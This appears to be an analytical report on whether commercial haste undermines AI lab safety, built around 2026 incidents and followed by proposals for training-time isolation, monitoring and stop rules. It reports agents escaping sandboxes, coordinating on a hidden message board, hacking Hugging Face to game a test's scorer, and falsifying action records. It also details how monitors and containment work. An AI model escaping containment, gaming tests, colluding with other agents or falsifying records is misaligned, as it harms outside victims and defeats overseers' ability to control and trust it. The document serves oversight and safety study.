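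Regulators also seem to affect safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors with longer reviews before their operating licences were granted later had fewer reportable safety events. Longer reviews may have given officials time to find faults. The result held up after many statistical controls, but other differences between the plants could still explain part of it.

### How pressure shaped the 737 MAX

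Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an updated version of an old airliner, to compete with a more fuel-efficient model from Airbus. The FAA approved it in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. A US House committee investigated and listed production pressures first among five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

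Part of the pressure came from a sales promise. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to treat new features as minor.

One of those features was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes a false reading triggered it. It then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The House report described several missed chances to make the design safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, the report attributed them to production pressures, flawed technical criteria and wrong assumptions about pilots' reaction times. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to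 such a fault within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

The FAA should have questioned such assumptions, but it delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the regulator's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Senate Commerce Committee, drawing on whistleblowers, said that Boeing had not listened to engineers with specialist knowledge and that production staff on the MAX faced "relentless" schedule pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

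A single disaster can't show how often schedule pressure makes a product unsafe, because companies also build many safe planes to tight schedules. Another limitation is that the majority party's staff wrote the House report. But the case does show how pressure can lead to an unsafe design without anyone deciding to build one, if engineers and managers accept a hopeful assumption when checking it would be expensive.

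It also points to a limit in Hausman's argument. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, which cost Boeing far more than simulator training would have. An expensive accident deters managers only if they think it could happen, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots made an accident look unlikely.

### Distress, targets and growth

The leading AI labs are not short of money in the way a struggling airline is. Anthropic's share sale alone would pay for plenty of testers. The evidence on financial distress is more relevant to labs that have fallen behind, though it could also apply to the leaders if investors stopped funding them before their revenue covered their costs.

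But a company can be under pressure without being in distress. Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found, according to a Brigham Young University summary, that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding that lower profits are associated with more accidents, though her data end in 1986, before Madsen's begin.

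Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found something similar in workplace injuries, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. One likely reason is that a small saving on safety can be enough for a manager just short of a target to reach it, whereas managers far ahead don't need the saving and managers far behind would still miss the target.

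A rich lab can face this kind of pressure. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, analysts will compare its results with their forecasts. Launch dates are targets too, and OpenAI's executives said the company tested models quickly to meet them.

Growth can also create shortages that money doesn't quickly fix. Cohn and Wardlaw mention fast growth as a possible alternative explanation for their results, because new employees lack experience and others may be overworked. Similarly, a lab that runs many more AI agents than it did a year ago needs people who know how to supervise them, and money can't give it extra weeks before a rival's launch. Boeing was profitable when it designed the MAX, so it is a closer comparison for the leading labs than a struggling airline would be.

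### How far the results apply to AI labs

The effects in these studies are fairly small. Gupta and colleagues found an 11% rise in deaths. If financial pressure raised a lab's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe by the same proportion, a 1% risk would become 1.11%, far less than the doubling assumed in the report's opening example. But the effect on AI labs could be larger, because frontier labs write most of their own safety rules, while airlines and nuclear plants work under detailed rules that limit cost-cutting.

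No statistical study can measure that effect directly, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Even with nearly a thousand accidents, Rose could barely detect a 7% change. Researchers will have to study less serious incidents, as she did with airline reports from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of operating margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents among small airlines, but higher profits were associated with more reported incidents among large ones.

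Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines might report a higher share of their incidents. Similarly, an AI lab that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than one that does little monitoring.

Hausman's assumption that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of disaster is also less reliable for AI. In a reactor, poor maintenance can cause brief shutdowns and can also contribute to a serious accident. An AI model, however, could make fewer everyday mistakes while getting better at hiding serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's Astra already shows better visible behaviour, but its reasoning is harder to monitor.

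The nuclear evidence is more useful as a guide to designing regulation. Under Hausman's explanation, owners take care because ordinary faults cost them money long before there is a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a regulator could also halt a training run for a week whenever a lab's monitoring failed, penalties would be frequent enough for managers to take them into account. But inspectors would have to be able to find the failures themselves, because a regulator that relied on the lab's staff could miss them, as the FAA missed the danger in MCAS.

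## Did commercial haste contribute to the incidents of 2026?

AI labs have a shorter accident record than airlines, but several incidents in 2026 were serious enough to examine individually. In each, a model in training or testing reached the internet or outside systems without permission. The largest was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research published a separate one the same day. Outsiders can use the two reports to reconstruct much of what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack and what they decided, and to look for signs of haste.

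### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers. The other was a research model that only a few employees used, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the model has to use a particular flaw to break into software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to find out the most the models could do.

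Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

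The agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the shared store and found exposed login details belonging to Hugging Face users. According to OpenAI's technical report, they combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its dataset servers and download four private collections of code. They went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

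The agents did all this to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible because the flaw they involved can't be used to break in. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for another way to pass. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected,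 so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would help the others, and at least 96 falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only in small trials. Much of this behaviour depended on the agents finding each other, so testers who examined one agent at a time could have missed it no matter how long they spent.

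Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security tools flagged agents that had broken into the company's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised on 20 July that this was probably the same attack. OpenAI announced this the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted maliciously.

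### Warnings in May, June and July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The first came during training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in the shared store asking whether another agent had it. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

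A month later, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who responded traced it to the test. They also saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

The third warning was harder to ignore, because on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. The next day, responders found that the agents had administrator control. They took the store down, blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the rebuild, agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

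OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the importance of the message board. It accepts that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

The problems in May may also have contributed to the attack in July. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had unintended access to the message board and the internet, so training could reward them for using both. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original, and OpenAI's automatic grading rewarded it. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the model's training runs. Fixing the store in July could not remove what the model had already learned.

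### Signs of haste

OpenAI's technical report does not mention a deadline, a shortage of staff or postponed security work as a cause of the break-in. This is only weak evidence that none of them contributed. Outside lawyers helped with the company's response, and a company that might be sued has little reason to volunteer that its staff were rushed. OpenAI also limited the report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

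The outside investigators couldn't supply the missing evidence. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation and how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 agents' records, nearly all from 7 July or later, so they looked only briefly at the earlier warnings. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that, while editing, they had kept in mind that a report could discourage other labs from inviting investigators. They stood by their conclusions, which are about the agents rather than the managers.

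Of the decisions we know about, resuming the tests on 7 July looks the most hurried. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could find an unknown flaw in the store and use it to take the store over. It fixed that flaw and kept relying on the store to contain the same kind of agent, which made sense only if the agents were unlikely to find another flaw. Boeing made a similarly hopeful assumption about how quickly pilots would react. However, any company would want to restore a service that its researchers depended on, and people can underestimate a new kind of attacker even when they aren't thinking about a launch.

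It also counts against the commercial explanation that OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so no launch date depended directly on that model's results. But a lab in a race may hurry its research as well as its products, and the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a relative of Astra, its next major release. (That model had gone through different training from Astra in its later stages, and OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved.)

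The decision of 27 June is harder to explain by commercial pressure. On-call staff decide dozens of such questions, and if strange behaviour by agents was common and had so far been harmless, they may have come to see it as routine. There is some evidence that it was common. A letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal to OpenAI (Blumenthal, 2026) cites a Time report in which an anonymous OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That remark is weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

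OpenAI had also left some security work undone. Before July, its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions concentrated on employees' use of its best models and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI explained this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and estimated that its new, wider monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A lab can therefore save substantial computing power by leaving some runs unmonitored, although OpenAI describes the gap as a judgment about risk and does not mention cost.

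Haste may also explain why the impossible tasks were left in the test, though a patient lab might have left them in too. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, but checking the unsolved ones would have taken skilled people a lot of time, and a lab in a hurry would be tempted to skip that work. However, a task that no model has solved may only be very hard, and the test is meant to show whether a new model can solve it.

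The executives' emails about hurrying tests show that release dates were affecting OpenAI's security decisions months before the break-in, but they don't tell us why staff let the run continue on 27 June or resumed testing ten days later. It seems likely that haste contributed to the weak monitoring and the quick restart, but OpenAI's underestimate of its own models explains more of what happened. (The two are related, since people with more time are more likely to question their assumptions.)

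### Similar failures elsewhere

If OpenAI's strategy caused the break-in, labs with a different strategy should have had fewer such incidents. Anthropic, which was founded with an emphasis on safety, is the obvious comparison. On 30 July, it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, had put malicious software online that ran on 15 systems.

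METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Not all were on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and comparing companies by number of incidents would penalise labs that monitor closely.

The four incidents with the clearest dates all began in training or evaluation, and none in a released product.

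| Lab and incident | Stage | Stated cause | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents set up a message board, May | Training | Tasks that needed files the agents couldn't reach | About 12 weeks |
| Anthropic: models broke into three organisations, from April | Evaluation | Badly configured tests | Three to four months after the earliest |
| OpenAI: agents attacked Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents | 10 days after the attack began |
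| OpenAI: a model reached the internet, September | Training | A configuration error | Five days or less |

(The first delay runs from the first message on 12 May to 5 August, when OpenAI described the message boards at a security conference. OpenAI dated the September incident to the 20th, according to Press Trust of India.)

The long delays don't necessarily mean the labs were hiding something, because a company can't disclose an attack it hasn't noticed. But such delays may leave victims not knowing for months what happened to them. Hugging Face learned within days who had attacked it, largely because its own investigation had turned up the same accounts and server names as OpenAI's.

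A shared technical weakness, shared commercial pressure, or both could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic failed in similar ways. Both labs train models to get results, and to measure a model's hacking ability they have to give it hacking tasks in an environment that might leak. They also compete for the same customers and may both be cutting corners to keep up. We can't tell which of these factors matters more by comparing two commercial rivals.

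A failure at a non-commercial organisation is more informative about the role of commercial haste. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated network. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had used real outside accounts and services to try to complete the exercise. The institute noticed on 28 July, after its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

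The institute has no customers or investors, so its trouble containing the model suggests that containment is difficult even without commercial pressure. But OpenAI trained the model, and if it hurried the training and rewarded cheating, the institute would have been testing a model already shaped by that haste. The institute's experience is therefore better evidence about why models get out of test environments than about why they try to.

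Technical difficulty also only partly explains the containment failures. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and two of the four stated causes in the table are configuration errors. More careful checking catches many such errors, and a race gives labs a reason to check less. The similar failures at different labs therefore weaken the claim that OpenAI was uniquely reckless, but they are compatible with the claim that competition made the whole industry careless.

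### The pauses

In the weeks after the break-in, OpenAI stopped more of its work than its critics might have expected. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

Even finding everything it needed to stop was difficult. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job using that family of models, but six days later they found another version still running.

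OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it to score higher. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed development of its Astra model, saying it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns. OpenAI acted on its written promise about Critical models before it was sure that the promise applied. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards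 good enough for release.

In the next incident, soon afterwards, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Some reports date this to 2 September, but Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's own report gives 20 September, which fits much better with the pause OpenAI announced by the 25th. This appears to be the incident David Robinson cited when he resigned, in which an automatic shutdown failed.

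OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 11 days at most.

During this pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

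Anthropic stopped less of its work. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not said how much any of its pauses cost. It wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it will have to pay for the extra computing for as long as the monitors run. It later said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI presumably lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though it could still offer the original Astra. Anthropic's partial pause probably cost less, since it stopped only some kinds of training.

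OpenAI paused twice within about two months, released Astra in between and remained one of the leading labs. A lab can evidently pause for a few weeks and stay competitive. Holden Karnofsky feared for a lab that paused alone, but he was mostly worried about pauses that might last for years, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether a lab could survive one of those.

### Whether labs stop only after an accident

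OpenAI responded much more strongly when its agents attacked another company than when they attacked OpenAI itself. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over part of its own systems, and it resumed hacking tests two days later. After it found on 20 July that agents had attacked Hugging Face, it kept much of its work on hold for weeks. The second discovery was more serious, so a stronger response was reasonable. But by then Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to the police, so we can't tell how much OpenAI would have paused if its agents had done the same damage and nobody outside had noticed.

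The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI based them on tests rather than on harm those models had done. Still, it made both decisions after the break-in, when politicians and journalists were watching closely. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, before any of these disclosures, but it limited who could use a finished model and did not stop any training. No commercial lab in these cases halted a major training run before an accident had drawn attention to the danger.

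A short pause is acceptable if the lab uses it to fix the problem. Another model got onto the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the company's first pause had fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI responded much faster the second time. Its monitors flagged the incident, staff contained it, and the public heard about it within days.

In each case, OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Its reasons for restarting in October were plausible, because it had attacked its own defences and repaired the flaws it found. But it had thought the store was safe enough on 7 July too. METR and Redwood, which found several more flaws in a separate review, said they had not verified the company's repairs.

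## Protocols for training and internal use

During its training pauses in 2026, OpenAI had to work out new safeguards. A rigorous protocol would settle them before a training run begins. It would specify what the lab must know before starting, what staff must watch for, when they must stop the run, and what would justify restarting it.

### Why a check at release is too late

During a reinforcement learning run, a model writes and executes code, uses software tools and tries many ways to finish a task, often in thousands of copies at once. It is also less trustworthy than the finished product because, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training.

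Internal use brings further dangers. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). Labs also use models to write training data and grade other models' answers, so a fault in one model can pass to later models before customers have used any of them.

Written rules still focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers models the company has released but covers internal models only "in some cases". Checks at release still help against misuse by customers, but they can't undo an attack a model made before release.

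### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Suppose a lab plans a six-week reinforcement learning run to train an agent that writes and tests software. The same training could make the agent better at hacking. The lab's capability threshold is a score of 60% on a hacking test. The model scores 30% now, and earlier runs added 5 to 10 points a week.

At the faster rate, the model will reach the threshold in three weeks. If the safeguards required beyond that point take four weeks to build, the lab has to start at least a week before the run. It should also repeat the test every week, because a test at the end of the run could come three weeks too late. The evidence for such a forecast is the scores of earlier models and smaller runs, and the accuracy of past forecasts. The forecast guards against discovering halfway through a run that the model can do something nobody has prepared for. In August,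 OpenAI similarly used smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards before restarting its largest run.

Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

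According to the Greek site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these figures are hard to compare between labs. One reason is that labs cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with 3,000 bits of uncertainty left. If one lab cuts the passage into 1,000 pieces, the average is 3 bits per piece and the perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other cuts it into 1,500 pieces, the average is 2 bits per piece and the perplexity is 2², or 4. Pachocki also says that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would therefore be a poor guide to how good the agent in this example might become at hacking, and the lab would still have to test that directly.

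A direct test needs fresh questions and testers who try hard to bring out the model's full ability. When OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and during the test it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Because a model can use a dangerous ability while being tested for it, the lab needs a secure environment before testing the model as well as before training it.

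### Isolation

An isolated environment is meant to keep a model's mistakes and misbehaviour inside the lab. In August, OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code. It also added network controls so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back permanent access rights. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had committed the company to training frontier models with no live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster of computers.

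Several barriers protect much better than one, provided they don't all depend on the same thing. If three barriers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if they share a component with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that opens all three, the chance of escape is about 1 in 1,000.

The lab therefore needs evidence from people and models that have tried hard to escape the sandbox. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says OpenAI recommends that labs use versions of the model from the training run itself for such tests, after analysing whether that is safe. The tests should cover the sandbox and every service the model could reach.

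In its own tests before the October restart, OpenAI found several ways onto the live internet and closed them. It found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*. That claim is narrowly worded and covers only the routes the agents tried.

Isolation takes engineering time and delays research. In mid-August OpenAI still had many jobs to move to the new environments, and it moved safety and alignment research first. An offline agent also can't practise on live websites, so it may be less prepared for the work customers will give it.

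### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's monitoring and remove the safeguards built into it. The lab can't get the copy back. By METR's count, eleven of the twelve published safety policies include measures to protect weights. The research institute RAND has proposed five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

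| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies in their highest-priority operations |

The right level depends on what a thief could do with the model. In the example, the lab might start at level 3, but by the third week it should reach any higher level that the hacking threshold requires. Protection against state-backed thieves may not be possible for years, which was one of Karnofsky's objections to Anthropic's old policy.

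Evidence that model weights are secure should include the results of attempted thefts by hired attackers, a list of everyone who can copy the weights, and proof that staff would notice an unusual transfer. Limits on outgoing data can give staff time to stop a theft. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the machines that hold them can send out only 1 gigabyte an hour, a full copy would take about 83 days. The same limit would slow a model that tries to copy itself.

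### Monitoring

Monitoring is for cases where isolation fails or the model does harm while isolated. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for every use of tools by Astra. By November, the rule covered all internal use of frontier models with tools.

OpenAI's estimated 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to running the model, not to adjusting it afterwards. If the agent in the example needs 1,000 chips to attempt its tasks, the monitors need about 200 more. If running the model accounts for 60% of a training run's computing, monitoring adds about 12% to the total. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies substantially between jobs.

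Having capable models read long records accounts for most of the expense, so OpenAI reviews activity in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the version the company published on 29 October. Cheap detectors first look for suspicious patterns inside the model as it works. An AI reviewer then reads the model's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Frontier training runs and internal coding work go straight to the AI reviewer.

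Monitoring needs more than one stage because of false alarms. Suppose a million records contain 100 dangerous ones. A detector that takes little compute catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless records, or about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and staff reading them all would soon stop paying attention. If a second reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90 of the real ones, about half of the remaining alarms are real.

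OpenAI also passes a random 5% of the activity cleared by the lightweight detectors to the next stage, which lets it estimate how many dangerous cases they miss. If that sample contained three dangerous cases, the detectors probably cleared about 60 in total.

Before the run starts, the lab should know how often and how quickly its monitors catch misbehaviour that staff have planted. Replays of old incidents, like OpenAI's replay of the July break-in, are weaker evidence. An unplanned breach is a better test, and OpenAI's monitoring did well in the one in September. The system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

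Monitors also need accurate records. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody, including an agent, can alter them, and never showing a model's written reasoning to the automatic graders used in training. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to produce it without behaving any better. These precautions may not keep the records useful, since Astra already writes down less than its predecessor. OpenAI says this makes it important to find ways of checking alignment that don't rely on written reasoning.

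### The stop rule

A stop rule specifies who must halt a run, on what evidence and how soon. Without one, tired staff may decide that strange behaviour is routine, or wait for proof while the damage grows.

Under its August rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

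These periods can add up. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing frontier runs at least every 30 minutes. Even if everyone meets the targets, a dangerous action might go unread for 30 minutes, wait another 30 for an alert and continue for 30 more while staff investigate, a total of 90 minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to get from a foothold to administrator access, so a 90-minute limit could have prevented much of that damage. More capable agents will get further in the same time, so the lab should shorten the limits as its models improve.

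The most important part of the rule covers what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff confirmed that its agents were behaving strangely and advised letting them continue. Under the August rule, the expected response would have been to pause, because a confirmed breach of a critical boundary does not count as a false alarm.

OpenAI has since proposed that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. Researchers don't have to build an off switch for each project, so one team's mistake is less likely to leave its run without one. The lab in the example should rehearse a shutdown before training begins, preferably at night and without warning the people on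 call, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September even though its alert worked.

False alarms also cost money. If the run costs $2 million a day, an unnecessary two-hour pause wastes about $167,000. One such pause a week for six weeks would waste $1 million, or about 1.2% of the run's $84 million total cost. A lab that can't accept that cost will be tempted to make its monitors less sensitive.

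### Restarting the run

Suppose the agent reaches a forbidden server in the fourth week, and staff stop the run. If the lab only repairs the flaw the agent used, the agent may find another, as OpenAI's agents did within two days of the company's July repair. Before restarting, the lab should know why the agent looked for a way out, why the barriers failed, and why the monitors did or didn't detect the breach. It should then have strong models attack the repaired environment for long enough that finding no flaws would be meaningful evidence that it is secure.

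The lab also has to determine what the model learned. If training rewarded the escape, the current version may be more likely to try again. Staff can restore a version saved before the first sign of trouble, correct the faulty grading and retrain. That might lose two weeks of work, but continuing with the later version would preserve the learned behavior.

OpenAI's guidelines add that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading another model. Otherwise the lab could delete the model but keep training on its output.

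Employees shouldn't receive the model automatically when the run finishes safely. OpenAI requires a separate safety review before each new stage. During training, when a model's alignment is least certain, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees need a model that can reach real files and services, so the lab has to loosen the isolation, and the case for internal use depends more on evidence that the model behaves well. The lab could begin with a few employees and read-only access to unimportant files, then allow more as evidence accumulates.

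### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is safe enough in a specified setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and applies safety cases to development as well as release.

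For the coding agent, the claim might be that the six-week run will not seriously harm anyone outside the lab. The argument could be that the agent is unlikely to attempt an attack, that the environment would probably contain any attack, and that staff would stop it before it did much damage. The evidence would be the results of the tests and rehearsals at each step. If the lab gives the agent a new tool or doubles the number of copies, the old evidence may no longer support the claim, and the lab has to revise its case.

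Writing the argument down exposes gaps that a list of safeguards can hide. A lab might have every safeguard on the list, including excellent monitors and a reliable off switch, but the argument would still fail if there were no evidence that anyone would respond to an alert in time.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has helped to develop safety cases for AI, sketched one arguing that an agent used inside a lab will not smuggle out sensitive data. A red team (people who play the attacker) makes a model try to do this in a copy of the real environment, and the lab uses the results to estimate the danger in real use. The argument doesn't assume that the model is well behaved, but it holds only if the red team got the model to use its full ability, the safeguards work as well in practice as in the test, and the lab's estimate is cautious.

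OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment, but not internal deployment or public release, which would need separate safety cases. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, the company said it had introduced them.

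### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the lab runs its agent 3,000 times in situations that tempt it to break the rules, and it never does. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

If a test produces no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A lab would need about 3 million runs without a failure to support a limit of one in a million.

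An upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate may be good enough if a failure means deleted files. But if the agent attempts a million tasks during training, there could still be almost 1,000 failures. If even one could be a serious cyberattack, a clean record of this length doesn't show that the run is safe.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the lab repeats 30 situations 100 times each, it learns much less than it would from 3,000 different ones. Tests of single agents are also weak evidence about groups of agents that can communicate.

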